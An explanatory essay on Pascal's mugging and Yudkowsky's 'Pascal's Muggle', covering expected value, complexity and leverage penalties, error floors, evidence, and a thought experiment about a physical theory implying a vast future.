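# Pascal's Muggle: priors against vast influence that no evidence can overcome

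## Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

Pascal's Muggle is a problem in epistemology and decision theory. It concerns an agent whose prior probability of having influence over vast numbers of people is so low that no possible experience could persuade it that it has such influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, named the problem in May 2013, taking "Muggle" from the Harry Potter novels, where it means a person without magic. The problem grew out of an attempt to solve an older puzzle of his, Pascal's mugging.

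In the older puzzle, a poorly dressed stranger, the Mugger, stops someone and asks for five dollars. In return he promises to save the lives of N people, where N is some enormous number. He says that he runs this world and many others as computer simulations, from a universe with computing power to spare, and that the N people live inside his simulations. He offers no evidence. Nearly everyone would refuse, and the puzzle is whether an agent who tries to maximize expected value can justify refusing.

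The puzzle first appeared in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (October 2007), where the stranger threatens to simulate and kill the N people unless he gets his money. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he offers to save them instead, which doesn't change the arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, in which Blaise Pascal hands over his wallet for the promise of a quintillion happy days.

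Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite cost of believing in God. The usual reply to the wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that once every option carries an infinite expected reward, the infinities cancel. This reply answers the wager but not the mugging, because the Mugger promises a finite reward, and finite numbers have definite sizes, so we can't assume they will cancel.

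### Expected value and the strength of evidence

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act. Suppose a good charity saves one life for every $5,000 it receives, so that five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life. If p is the probability that paying the Mugger would save his N people, paying him beats giving to the charity whenever p × N is greater than 1/1000. For a million people, p must be above one in a billion, and it is easy to think the Mugger less credible than that. But he can always choose a larger N. If p does not fall as N rises, then for a large enough N, paying him has a higher expected value than giving to the charity.

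So everything depends on how the agent sets p. The standard theory of how probabilities should respond to evidence is Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use with odds. If H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence, then

odds on H after seeing E = odds on H before seeing E × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable E is if H is true than if H is false. A hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 ends at odds of 1 to 10. One bit of evidence is a doubling of the odds. Bits add where ratios multiply, so twenty bits is a likelihood ratio of 2^20, or 1,048,576.

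Yudkowsky's example in *Pascal's Muggle* shows that people routinely overcome million-to-one priors just by looking at things. Before you flip a coin 20 times, the probability of the exact sequence you will get is less than one in a million. Afterwards you readily believe in that sequence, because what you saw is more than a million times more probable if the coin landed that way than if it did not. A low prior is no obstacle to belief as long as evidence of matching strength is available.

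### Why the complexity penalty is too weak

The Mugger has shown no evidence, so at the start p is just the prior. The most common formal way to set a prior is a version of Occam's razor, which says that a hypothesis is less probable the more it takes to describe it. In the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's version, the length of a description is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis. This number is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, K, and the prior probability is roughly 2^−K, a reduction known as the complexity penalty. A hypothesis of 20 bits starts at about one in a million and needs evidence of about a million to one to reach even odds.

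The length of an explanation in English is a poor guide to K. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program that simulates Thor, a complete mind with moods and intentions, would be far longer than one that simulates Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Similarly, a full description of the Mugger's story would have to specify the laws of the universe above this one, the Mugger's state of mind, and whatever connects him to the body standing in the alley. A defender of the complexity penalty can therefore fairly say that the story's K is much larger than it sounds.

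This penalty is enough for some values of N. Suppose the Mugger offers to save a googol people, 10^100. Since 2^−332 is about 10^−100, the penalty cancels the payoff if his story takes 332 bits to specify, and it seems safe to assume that a universe with an operator who talks to the agent takes many more. The offer's expected value is then a tiny fraction of a life, so the agent can keep the five dollars.

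If the mugger instead offers a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of a googol, the story would need a complexity of more than a googol bits to cancel that number. The observable universe has something like 10^80 atoms, so that is at least a hundred billion billion bits per atom. Nobody can believe that a story told in a paragraph is that complex. Changing "googol" to "googolplex" adds only a few bits to the program, for one more exponentiation, while vastly increasing the number of lives.

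A googolplex is small by the standards of this literature. Yudkowsky uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, in which one arrow means exponentiation and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation. 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27. Two arrows give a tower of exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. No one could write that number out in digits, but a very short program could compute it with enough time and memory. The mugger in the original 2007 version used four arrows.

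The gap exists because K measures only a program's length, not its running time or memory use. A prior could penalize those too. In *Pascal's Mugging* Yudkowsky considered this and asked, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" He was worried about what else such a prior would lead one to believe. Real galaxies take far more computation than points of light on a painted backdrop, so the prior would favor the backdrop. So small a universe seems to me too much to accept for the sake of solving the problem, and Yudkowsky did not take the idea further.

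Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's quintillion (10^18) days were too few to pose the problem, because he was willing to assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random stranger running the universe. The penalty is a single exponential, so it takes at least two exponentiations to outgrow it. He also came to regret the name "Pascal's mugging", because people had started using it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probabilities were low.

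### Sums that never settle

Refusing to pay the five dollars would not remove the difficulty, which arises even without a Mugger. An agent that weighs hypotheses by complexity must consider every hypothesis about what its acts might lead to, whether or not anyone asserts it. Take the family of hypotheses on which some act of yours decides the fate of 3↑↑n people, one for each whole number n. Suppose the background story takes a thousand bits to describe, for a penalty of about 10^−301. Specifying n takes only a few more bits. At n = 4, the number of people has more than three trillion digits, and the penalty removes about three hundred of them. At n = 5, the number of digits is itself a number with trillions of digits. When the agent adds up the expected number of people affected, each term is far larger than the one before it, so the total grows without limit.

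The same prior causes no such problem when the agent uses it to predict what it will see next. A hypothesis can give an observation a probability of at most 1, so its contribution to the prediction cannot exceed its weight. The weights shrink quickly, and the sum converges. Values have no upper bound, at least if every additional life counts as much as the last, so the same weights give expected values that do not exist. The agent therefore cannot rank any two acts, including paying and not paying.

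This is worse than losing five dollars. It also undercuts one of the simpler responses, accepting the conclusion and paying, because paying is right only if the calculation has a result, and here it has none. The EA Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging is somewhat sympathetic to that response on the grounds that human intuitions about very large and very small numbers are unreliable, which may be true.

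Another response, made by several readers of the 2007 post, is that the Mugger might just as well do the opposite of what he says. Perhaps he saves the people only if you *refuse*, or kills them if you pay, and the possibilities cancel out. This works only if they cancel exactly. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a difference of one part in a googolplex between the two probabilities would still determine the decision. It is also hard to see how they could cancel exactly, since the Mugger has said which he will do, and even a stranger's word must count for a little. An agent that calculated the two probabilities without wanting them to match would have no reason to conclude that they did.

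One might also ignore every probability below some cutoff. The EA Forum entry objects that any particular cutoff looks arbitrary and, more seriously, that whether a risk falls below it depends on how one divides the possibilities. A risk of one in 100 per century is the same as a risk of one in about 5.2 billion per minute. An agent with a cutoff between those two figures would attend to the risk when it is stated per century and ignore it when it is stated per minute.

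In 2007, Yudkowsky was partly interested in how machines would handle the problem. A person can dismiss the Mugger without knowing what is wrong with the argument, but a program that computes expected values from a complexity prior would act on the result. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not yet state the rule by which he himself dismissed the Mugger. That rule might be the missing part of the theory.

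### Hanson's counting argument

Two days after the post went up, the economist Robin Hanson supplied a candidate in a short comment. Other readers had proposed giving a low prior to states of the world in which many people get hurt. Hanson wrote that it might be more promising to assume that such states have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect." The weakness of the earlier proposal is that physical laws don't depend on how many people get hurt. As one reply in the thread pointed out, the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they could not skip the calculation just by assuming that so many deaths were improbable.

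On this view, it is improbable that you, out of 3↑↑↑3 people, would be the one who controls what happens to the rest, however probable it is that a universe with that many people exists. Michael Vassar, another commenter, remarked that this was easy to prove, and Yudkowsky then saw how to use the idea. If N people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's existence, so the probability that any one person's choice determines whether everyone else exists has to fall in proportion to N.

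The leverage penalty is Yudkowsky's later name for a prior of about 1/N for being in a position to decide the fate of N people. In *Pascal's Muggle* he set out Hanson's reasoning more carefully. He counts someone as "solely responsible" for an event if the chain of causes leading to it runs through no more than 10 people's decisions, so at most 10 people can be solely responsible for any one event. He defines a person's "fate" as something so decisive that it can be settled on at most 10 occasions in that person's life. An agent picked at random from all the agents in reality therefore has a chance of at most 100/N of being solely responsible for the fate of N people.

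The bound comes from counting pairs of a decider and a person whose fate that decider helps to settle. Let there be R people. Each person's fate is settled on at most 10 occasions, by at most 10 deciders each time, so each is the person affected in at most 100 pairs, and there are at most 100R pairs in total. Anyone responsible for X people is the decider in X pairs. There can therefore be at most 100R/X such deciders, and a randomly chosen person among the R has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

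For example, if each fate has exactly one decider, the 100 becomes a 1. Then in a world of 8 billion people, at most 8,000 (one in a million) can each have sole control over the fates of a million people, however that power is distributed.

The tens are placeholders. Replacing them with thousands would change the 100 to a million, which is a negligible difference next to 3↑↑↑3. The result also doesn't depend on the size of the population, the laws of physics or how complex the universe is, as long as the number of people is finite. (The count breaks down for infinite networks of causes, and Yudkowsky suspected that the fault then lay with infinity.) The argument does make one substantial assumption, that before looking at any evidence an agent should regard itself as a random draw from all the agents there are. If we grant that, the leverage penalty has a justification that doesn't depend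 on the Mugger, unlike a cutoff or a penalty on computation.

Its effect on the Mugger's offer is simple. He promises N lives, the agent's prior that it can affect N lives is 1/N, and

N × 1/N = 1.

The expected value of paying is one life whether the Mugger offers to save a thousand lives, a googolplex or 3↑↑↑3. With Hanson's looser bound, it is at most a hundred lives. Neither figure depends on N, so the Mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. The agent reaches this result without rounding any probability down to zero or pretending that the lives would not matter. One expected life for five dollars would still be a bargain, and an endless series of such offers would still add up to infinity, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the leverage penalty in addition to the complexity penalty.

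Yudkowsky published a short version of *Pascal's Muggle* on 5 May 2013 and the full version on 8 May, more than five years after Hanson's comment. By then he had found a problem with the idea. If the prior probability of being able to help N people is 1/N, and N is a googolplex, no evidence a human being could receive would overcome that prior. The agent must go on disbelieving the Mugger even after he tears open the sky and appears in the gap. Such an agent is a Pascal's Muggle, and it could never find out that it was able to help a googolplex people, even if it was.

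## How much evidence the penalty demands

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky continues the scene in the alley after the Muggle has refused to pay five dollars to save a googolplex people, citing her prior of one in a googolplex. A wind rises, the Mugger's shabby clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies twinkling inside them, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. People in the next street start to scream, so evidently they can see it too. The gap shows an image of the Mugger sitting at a keyboard and monitor. He mentions an old dispute among his people about how to add up expected values, says he wants the video for a decision theory conference, and asks whether she will pay now.

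She won't, because although she agrees he has given her evidence, she says it isn't enough. He offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, or to teach her the physics of his own universe and let her play with the program that contains the googolplex people. She says nothing of the kind could work. He points out a green button on the console in the sky and says he only has to press it. He then shrugs and vanishes in a puff of purple mist, and the gap closes, taking the button with it.

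The Muggle accepts what she sees. She tells the Mugger she can believe that he is a Matrix Lord, Yudkowsky's name for a being who runs our world as a simulation, but not that he will save a googolplex people once she has paid. These two claims have very different priors. The existence of a Matrix Lord incurs only the complexity penalty. At a thousand bits, that gives a prior of about 10^−301, which doesn't shrink when he names a larger number. The claim that her five dollars will save a googolplex people also incurs the leverage penalty, which divides the prior by a further googolplex.

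The open sky is also very weak evidence that the Matrix Lord will keep his promise, though it is strong evidence that he is a Matrix Lord. One who meant to pocket the money and save nobody could tear open the sky just as easily as an honest one. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore close to 1, so the Muggle has to choose between them mostly on their priors, and is "absolutely, absolutely, absolutely confident" that the Matrix Lord is lying.

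### The error floor

How much evidence would be enough? Let H be the hypothesis that the Mugger will save his N people if she pays, and let p be its prior probability. Let E be everything she experiences in the alley. The probability of E if H is true cannot exceed 1. The probability of E if H is false cannot fall below the chance that she would have the same experience anyway, through hallucination, deception or luck. Call the lowest value she can reasonably give to that chance the error floor, e. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/e, and when p is small,

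posterior odds on H ≤ p/(1 − p) × 1/e ≈ p/e.

She can reach even odds only if e is no larger than p.

For example, suppose a hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, and the best evidence for it would mislead her one time in a billion. Her odds can rise to 1,000 to 1 in favor. If the prior is one in a trillion, the same evidence leaves her at 1,000 to 1 against. More evidence helps only if it lowers e, and it often lowers e less than one would hope. If two witnesses are each wrong one time in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong one time in a million. But if the Muggle is dreaming, she is also dreaming the screams in the street and would dream the reports from the observatories, so a great many astronomers might add almost nothing.

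For a googolplex, p is 10 to the power of minus a googol. Each factor of ten is about 3.32 bits, so the Muggle needs about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, which Yudkowsky describes as "on the order of a googol". She also needs an error floor of one in a googolplex or lower. She says this is impossible because the chance that her neurons spontaneously rearranged themselves to fake whatever she saw is higher than that.

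A rough calculation supports her. A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms. Suppose that faking the experience required every one of them to jump to a particular place, and that each had one chance in 10^100 of doing so. The chance of them all doing it would be 10^−100 multiplied by itself 10^26 times, which is 10^(−10^28). One in a googolplex is 10^(−10^100), which is far smaller. No body made of a reasonable number of atoms can have an error floor that low. This limit applies whether the claim comes from a stranger in an alley or, as in another of Yudkowsky's examples, from a colleague's theory of dark energy.

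The Muggle compares her prior of one in a googolplex to a prior of exactly zero, which no evidence can change under Bayes's rule. Evidence of a billion to one does raise her prior to a billion in a googolplex, but that is still too small to affect what she believes.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the EA Forum, defends extreme confidence that any such mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. ("Recklessness" here means chasing tiny chances of enormous payoffs.) The post accepts that someone whose prior severely penalizes large effects may still find evidence for them. By the bound above, that evidence can convince her only if its error floor is lower than the penalty. The policy is therefore much less dogmatic for a claim about a million people than for one about a googolplex.

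Yudkowsky also capped the evidence a person could take in over a lifetime. He gave a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) to 1 as "the absurdly most", assuming that the senses deliver a megabit per second for a century and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. Those assumptions give a much lower figure. A century is about 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, so the senses would deliver 3.16 × 10^15 bits. A bit that is wrong one time in 10^12 can favor a hypothesis by at most about 10^12 to 1. If the errors are independent, these ratios multiply, so the cap should be 10^(12 × 3.16 × 10^15), or roughly 10^(4 × 10^16), to 1.

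His exponent is more than two billion times too big, but this doesn't matter for the argument, because both exponents are far smaller than the googol that a googolplex requires. At the rate his assumptions allow, the Muggle would have to watch the sky for more than 10^85 years.

Even the lower cap is too high, because errors in perception are not independent. A hallucination gets millions of bits wrong at once. Yudkowsky expected something more exotic, such as Boltzmann brains, to set the limit long before the cap did. Boltzmann brains are minds that form from randomly moving particles, with false memories.

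This is also a problem for the Muggle's more modest belief. If a Matrix Lord has a prior of 10^−301, then believing in one requires an error floor below 10^−301, and people dream, take drugs and lose their minds far more often than that. One reader of the post commented that, faced with this kind of display, he would strongly suspect that he was dreaming or drugged, or that some device was controlling his perceptions. That seems right, at least for the first few minutes. But enough further experience of the right kind could in principle overcome a prior of 10^−301, which is nowhere near the lifetime cap.

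Another reader argued that he could ignore the error floor. If he were dreaming or insane, it wouldn't matter whether he handed over five imaginary dollars, so he might as well decide as if his senses were working. Other commenters objected that some choices might make recovery from a delusion more likely, and that someone who reasoned this way could not cope with optical illusions or misdirection. The argument also covers only hallucinations, not the possibility that the Matrix Lord is real but lying, in which case the reader would lose five real dollars.

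### Bits of data and bits of evidence

The Muggle's weakest reason for refusing is that she needs about a googol bits of evidence, and no sensory experience contains a googol bits. She confuses bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, with bits of data, which are the 0s and 1s that someone receives.

*Basic question about bits of evidence vs. bits of information*, a question on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how the difference confuses people. Its author wants to know the value of one random binary digit. A source that is right two times out of three supplies one bit of evidence about the digit, because 2/3 divided by 1/3 is 2. No finite number of bits of evidence will make the author certain of the digit, even though its value is only one bit of information.

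How much evidence a bit of data carries depends on how reliable its source is. A single binary digit carries ten bits of evidence if its source is wrong one time in 1,025, and about 40 if its source is wrong one time in a trillion. An hour of television static contains a huge amount of data but is evidence for practically nothing. So the limit on how many megabits per second the Muggle's eyes can send her brain doesn't determine how much she can learn from them.

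A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that probability theory allows an agent to assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to the next bit it receives being a zero. If a zero then arrives, that single bit can be enough to make the agent believe something that was just as improbable a moment earlier. In the same way, the Muggle could have started with a prior of about 1/N for ever seeing the sky open. Suppose she were certain to see it open if the Mugger was telling the truth, and had only a 1/N chance of seeing it otherwise. Seeing it open would then give her a likelihood ratio of N to 1, which exactly offsets the leverage penalty and leaves her at even odds. The commenter suggested considering such a prior only if every other solution looked bad.

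Another reader replied that it would be crazy to be that certain about what one is going to see. People hallucinate, and light and sound could even converge by chance in a pattern that looks and sounds exactly like a Matrix Lord. An agent that set its error floor at 1/N would be claiming that its senses were vastly more reliable than it had any reason to think, just to make sure that it never mistook a real Matrix Lord for a false alarm.

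A third reader argued that an agent with no experience should not expect a 1 much more than a 0, and that even an enormous run of 1s would not make the next 0 as improbable as the proposal needs. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this kind of case, puts the probability that the next digit is a 0 at 1/(n + 2) if all n digits so far have been 1s. After a century of nothing but 1s at a megabit per second, that probability would be about 3 × 10^−16. Other rules would give lower numbers, but an agent could reach one in a googolplex only if it had been nearly that certain from the start.

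So the Muggle is right that she can't be convinced, but the reason is her error floor, and faster eyes would be no help.

The commenters' disagreement depends on the distinction between the experience of seeing the sky open and the event of its opening. Philosophers have long argued about what an experience makes certain. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, proposes that an agent's space of possibilities may have an extra, "imaginary" dimension, and that perceptual experiences confer certainty on propositions in that dimension. On this view, the Muggle can be certain of such a proposition as soon as she looks up, but it doesn't follow that she can be certain about the sky, which is what the Mugger wants her to draw conclusions from.

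### Leverage that ordinary experience can support

Ordinary encounters can still supply strong evidence. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The prior odds that a given person is called Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. After hearing his name, he guesses, the listener would have bet at 20 to 1 that "Mark Xu" was the name on his driver's license. Two spoken words had therefore supplied a likelihood ratio of 20 million to 1, or about 24 bits. Xu thinks many ordinary encounters involve ratios of this size, such as reading on Wikipedia that a city is the capital of a country, or hearing someone say that they can juggle.

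A pack of cards works like the 20 coin flips, on a larger scale. There are about 8 × 10^67 ways to order 52 cards, so each order has a prior probability of about 10^−68. When you deal the pack face up, you come to believe in one of those orders from roughly 226 bits of evidence.

Yudkowsky's main example of a leverage penalty that evidence *can* overcome happens to involve the same number. Suppose the universe is as it appears, with no aliens in it, and humanity eventually spreads to all the galaxies it can reach. These contain about 10^80 atoms, and Yudkowsky supposes that they could support about 10^80 centuries of life. (He copied the number over and wasn't trying to make a proper estimate, which would have to consider how much energy is available and how much computation a century of life takes.) About 10^11 humans have lived so far, none of them for much more than a century. If their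 actions determine whether that future happens, they are responsible for the fate of 10^80 centuries of life.

Isn't that terribly improbable? Hanson's bound, 10 × 10/X, allowed for 10 people to share the responsibility. Here 10^11 people share it, so the bound becomes

10^11 × 10/10^80 = 10^−68.

That is 226 bits, about the same as for the pack of cards. On these assumptions, the prior probability of being an Earthling is so low that a very modest person might refuse to believe they are one.

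Looking around a room provides enough evidence to overcome the penalty. Taken at face value, only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life are lived by creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on Earth. If nobody else ever has experiences like yours, having them favors your being an Earthling by a factor of about 10^69, slightly more than the penalty requires. Yudkowsky thinks a few megabits of looking around and remembering things would be enough.

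He then considers someone who thinks she is special even for an Earthling, perhaps one of 10,000 people in history who make a major contribution to a project that prevents human extinction and so saves the galaxies. Although this belief looks arrogant, 10,000 out of 10^11 is one in ten million, which adds about 23 bits to the 226 she already needed to be an Earthling. Most arguments for rejecting the 23 bits would apply far more strongly to the 226.

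We may not be able to take our experiences at face value, because future civilizations might simulate their ancestors, a possibility Yudkowsky himself raises. If there are 10^20 simulated people with your experiences for every real one, your experiences no longer show that you are on the original Earth, and your expected influence falls by a factor of 10^20. (This would still leave 10^60 centuries of life, so it isn't obviously a reason to stop caring.) Yudkowsky argues that the leverage penalty doesn't force anyone to believe in the simulations, because he thinks 10^80 centuries of life would not contain enough random hallucinations of life on Earth to outnumber the real thing. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how many deliberate simulations there are, and how easily we clear the 226 bits depends on that number.

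A comment under Xu's essay gives another reason for caution, using the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are also fishy. If you deal a pack of cards and get a jumble, that exact order was very unlikely, but there is nothing to explain. Getting every suit in order from two to ace is just as unlikely given a fair shuffle, but there is a more believable explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the cards. MacAskill considers the claim that we live at an extremely special time to be fishy in this sense.

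In terms of the error floor, a fishy claim has a high e, because some reasonably probable alternative would produce the same evidence. Yudkowsky's calculation shows that a prior of 10^−68 is no barrier in itself, but it can't rule out such an alternative, for example that the pack was never shuffled.

### Experiences as rare as the leverage

Yudkowsky draws a general rule from the Earthling case. A coherent picture of the universe has to imply that your experiences are at least as rare as your leverage is large. Suppose you think you are the one person among N who decides what happens to the rest. If a fraction e of the others have the same experiences without having that power, there are about e × N of them, and the odds that you are the one who has it are 1 to e × N. To reach even odds, you have to think that no more than about one other person has your experiences without the power.

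The Earthling can meet this requirement if the face-value picture is right, but the Muggle in the alley cannot. If the Mugger is telling the truth, there are at least a googolplex people, and some of them will be hallucinating this scene. Suppose the chance of such a hallucination is only one in 10^1000, which is surely too low. Then 10^(10^100 − 1000) people are hallucinating it, and only one person is really experiencing it. Dividing a googolplex by 10^1000 removes only a thousand of its googol zeros, which makes no practical difference. The population that makes the offer so attractive also includes the people who are wrong about having received it, so naming a larger number increases both the offer's appeal and the number of people who are mistaken.

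One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* explained this with a lottery. On a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people, Catherine wins the draw, and a lottery official comes to her door and asks for her ID card to verify it. But some people have been dressing up as lottery officials and running off with other people's cards. Only one person in 3↑↑3, or about 7.6 trillion, does this, but on a planet that size there are still more pranksters than anyone could write out, and only one official. Catherine should therefore keep her card, even if the prize is worth trillions of times more to her than the card, and so she never collects her winnings. On this reader's view, the leverage penalty is just the ratio of officials to pranksters.

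### The Muggle who questions everything

A person can become a Muggle without any enormous numbers. Yudkowsky describes someone who accepts a prior of only one in a million that she is in a position to do something very important, and then finds a reason to dismiss everything that might overcome it. She reasons that a lot of people think they are important and nearly all of them are deluded, so she probably is too. If she comes up with an argument that she isn't deluded, she dismisses it as just what a deluded person would come up with. She has put herself in a reference class, a group of cases she treats as equivalent to her own when estimating a probability, and she accepts no evidence that her case is different.

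The first part of this reasoning is sound. Suppose one person in a million really is in such a position, and one in a thousand wrongly thinks so. Someone whose only evidence is her own belief should then put the odds that she is right at 1 to 1,000. Now suppose she makes a series of predictions about her work, which outsiders check, and only one deluded person in 100,000 would pass this test. The error floor drops from 10^−3 to 10^−8, and if she passes, the odds that she is right become 100 to 1.

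The Muggle refuses to take this step. She says she might be deluded about the predictions, the outsiders, or how hard the test was. She can say the same of any test, so her e stays at one in a thousand, and no test can overcome a prior of one in a million.

Yudkowsky objects that she accepts the improbability without question and scrutinizes only the evidence. She could also have asked where the one in a million came from. By the same standard, she should conclude that she is deluded about being an Earthling, since Earthlings are much rarer than important people. He does not believe that the only people who can save the world are those who can't tell themselves from crackpots.

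Some kinds of evidence do have a high error floor. Marcello Herreshoff, commenting on Xu's essay, imagines that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driver's license. Then looking at a license can never make you more than 99.9% sure that you are talking to the real Mark Xu, however carefully you examine it. Herreshoff also suspects that very large likelihood ratios more often make an improbable idea worth considering than make a serious possibility nearly certain. Most of Xu's 24 bits were of the first kind. But the ceiling in Herreshoff's example applies only to licenses, and other evidence, such as a call to Xu's mother, could make you more certain.

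Satvik Beri, who works in data science, objected to another of Xu's examples. Xu had suggested that evidence of 200 to 1 would be enough to convince a trader that she had an even chance of being in the top 1%, and that such evidence might be easy to get. (99 to 1 would be enough.) Beri replied that a year of excellent returns, which another commenter had proposed as evidence, was much weaker evidence than it looked. Markets stay in the same regime for long periods, so a strategy that does well one year will often be average the next. He added that studies of hedge fund managers found almost no correlation between their performance in one five-year period and in the following year. Xu answered that he had never said how large the returns had to be or how long they had to last.

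Beri's trader should be modest because a whole year of good trades may amount to a single piece of luck. That is a specific reason to doubt one kind of evidence, and she can address it, for example by waiting to see whether her returns survive a change in the market. The Muggle would instead say that she might be deluded about the returns.

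## Physical theories that imply a vast future

A few days after the Mugger vanishes, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute comes excitedly to her office. The colleague has explained dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, with a few simple equations that fit all the petabytes of telescope data. The Muggle is excited too, until she works out that if the equations are true, our descendants will be able to use dark energy for computing and could create around a googolplex people that way. Those people will never exist if we blow ourselves up first, so their fate depends on us. The prior probability of our having that much influence is about one in a googolplex, so she tells her colleague that the equations must be wrong.

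The second story in *Pascal's Muggle* is a harder case for the leverage penalty than the first. In the alley, the Muggle had some reason to say the Matrix Lord was lying, since he had picked the number himself and wanted her money. Her colleague wants nothing from her, and the googolplex comes from the Muggle's own rough calculation. The evidence is ordinary science that any other physicist could check.

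One commenter on the post thought the physics version was the better thought experiment for a related reason. People often answer the Mugger by saying that paying him might just as easily do enormous harm. Someone who has done the experiments and knows what she is doing has no reason to think that, so her only ground for rejecting her own results would be that their implications were too large. The commenter agreed that a researcher who asks for five dollars to look into something with an implausible payoff is not much different from the Mugger, but noted that the colleague has already done the research.

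She defends her equations by suggesting that they may be right, but that everything she does is exactly balanced, to about the googolth decimal place, in its effect on the chance that Earth gives rise to an intergalactic civilization. She would then have no leverage for the Muggle to penalize. The Muggle asks how that could work. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so one person's share of influence over the future can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion leaves 10^(10^100 − 13), which removes only 13 of the googol zeros.

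The colleague's influence would be as small as one expected life only if her choices left the chance of that civilization unchanged to a googol decimal places. Nothing in a theory of dark energy would ensure this. Even holding a door for someone changes the chance by more than that, because that person catches a different train and meets different people. The Muggle's own choices would also have to leave the chance unchanged to the same precision, or the Muggle would still have to reject the equations because of her own influence.

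Another commenter objected that nobody evaluates physical theories this way. If we did, we would have to reject Archimedes' law of buoyancy, which led to ocean travel and naval battles that affected billions of people, and relativity, whose speed limit keeps countless future people from reaching the stars. The commenter argued that we should judge a theory by whether it fits the data and makes good predictions. Others replied that a speed limit reduces our leverage, and that seeing something float in a bathtub is evidence enough to easily outweigh a penalty of ten billion to one. These replies explain why the penalty has not yet interfered with physics, but they don't show that we should let it interfere if it ever did make a difference.

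Another reply was that "fits the data" is not a complete rule. Anyone stating it formally, as the builder of an AI would have to, needs a prior, because endlessly many theories fit any set of data. But it doesn't follow that the prior has to fall with the number of people a theory would let us affect.

### Penalizing the theory or the position

The leverage penalty doesn't force the Muggle to reject the equations. The penalty applies to the claim that we are among the earliest people in a vast future that depends on us. It would carry over to the equations only if they implied that claim, and they don't. Dark energy could work exactly as the equations say in a universe where humanity dies out next century.

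Some numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose T starts at odds of one to a billion against its rivals, none of which allows a future of anything like this size, and the data favor T by a trillion to one. (A perfect fit to petabytes of data might seem to be worth far more, but a software bug or a fraud could produce one too, and that sets the error floor.) Without a leverage penalty, the odds on T are then 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that if T is true, there is an even chance that humanity survives to create the googolplex people. The 1,000 then splits into two equal parts. With N for a googolplex, the relative weights are:

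| Hypothesis | No leverage penalty | Penalty on the theory | Penalty on the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is false | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T is true, but the vast future never happens | 500 | 500/N | 500 |
| T and C are both true | 500 | 500/N | 500/N |

If the Muggle penalizes the theory, the odds on T are 1,000 to a googolplex. Another trillion-to-one result from the telescopes would remove only 12 more zeros from the googolplex, leaving her confidence in T practically unchanged.

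Her opinion of the equations would also depend on matters irrelevant to whether they are true. If an engineer proved that no machine could ever use dark energy for computing, the googolplex people would drop out of the calculation, and T would go from almost impossible to almost certain without any new observation of the sky. News that an unstoppable asteroid was about to kill everyone would raise the probability of the colleague's theory just as much.

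One commenter pointed out that a rough calculation gives only a range, such as half a googolplex to two googolplexes of people. Any exact number in that range is absurdly improbable, but the range contains more than a googolplex whole numbers, and their probabilities might add up to something substantial. This would help if the penalty applied separately to each exact number, but Hanson's bound of 100/X covers everyone responsible for *at least* X people. The prior for half a googolplex or more is therefore at most 200 in a googolplex, however many numbers the range contains.

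Another commenter proposed treating the two cases differently by penalizing the memory needed to run a universe. Just counting N people takes about log₂ N bits, so the penalty multiplies the probability by 2^(−log₂ N), or 1/N, which makes the Mugger's claim hopeless. The commenter told the physicist that she had enough evidence and that they should build a computer based on her model to see whether it worked. But a universe in which our descendants create a googolplex people needs just as much memory as the Mugger's, so the penalty rules it out too. The commenter can believe the physicist only by assuming that those people will never exist.

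That assumption is what penalizing the position leads to. Only the last row of the table pays the penalty, so T keeps odds of 500 to 1, or a probability of about 99.8%, while C falls to about one in a googolplex. More generally,

odds on T ≈ 1,000 × P(C is false, given T),

where P is the Muggle's estimate before she applies the penalty. She has to reject the equations only if that estimate is below one in a thousand. In other words, she must already be more than 99.9% sure that if T is true, humanity will survive, harness dark energy and create a googolplex people. A calculation on the back of an envelope can't justify that, so in the story as Yudkowsky tells it, she is wrong to reject the equations even by her own rule.

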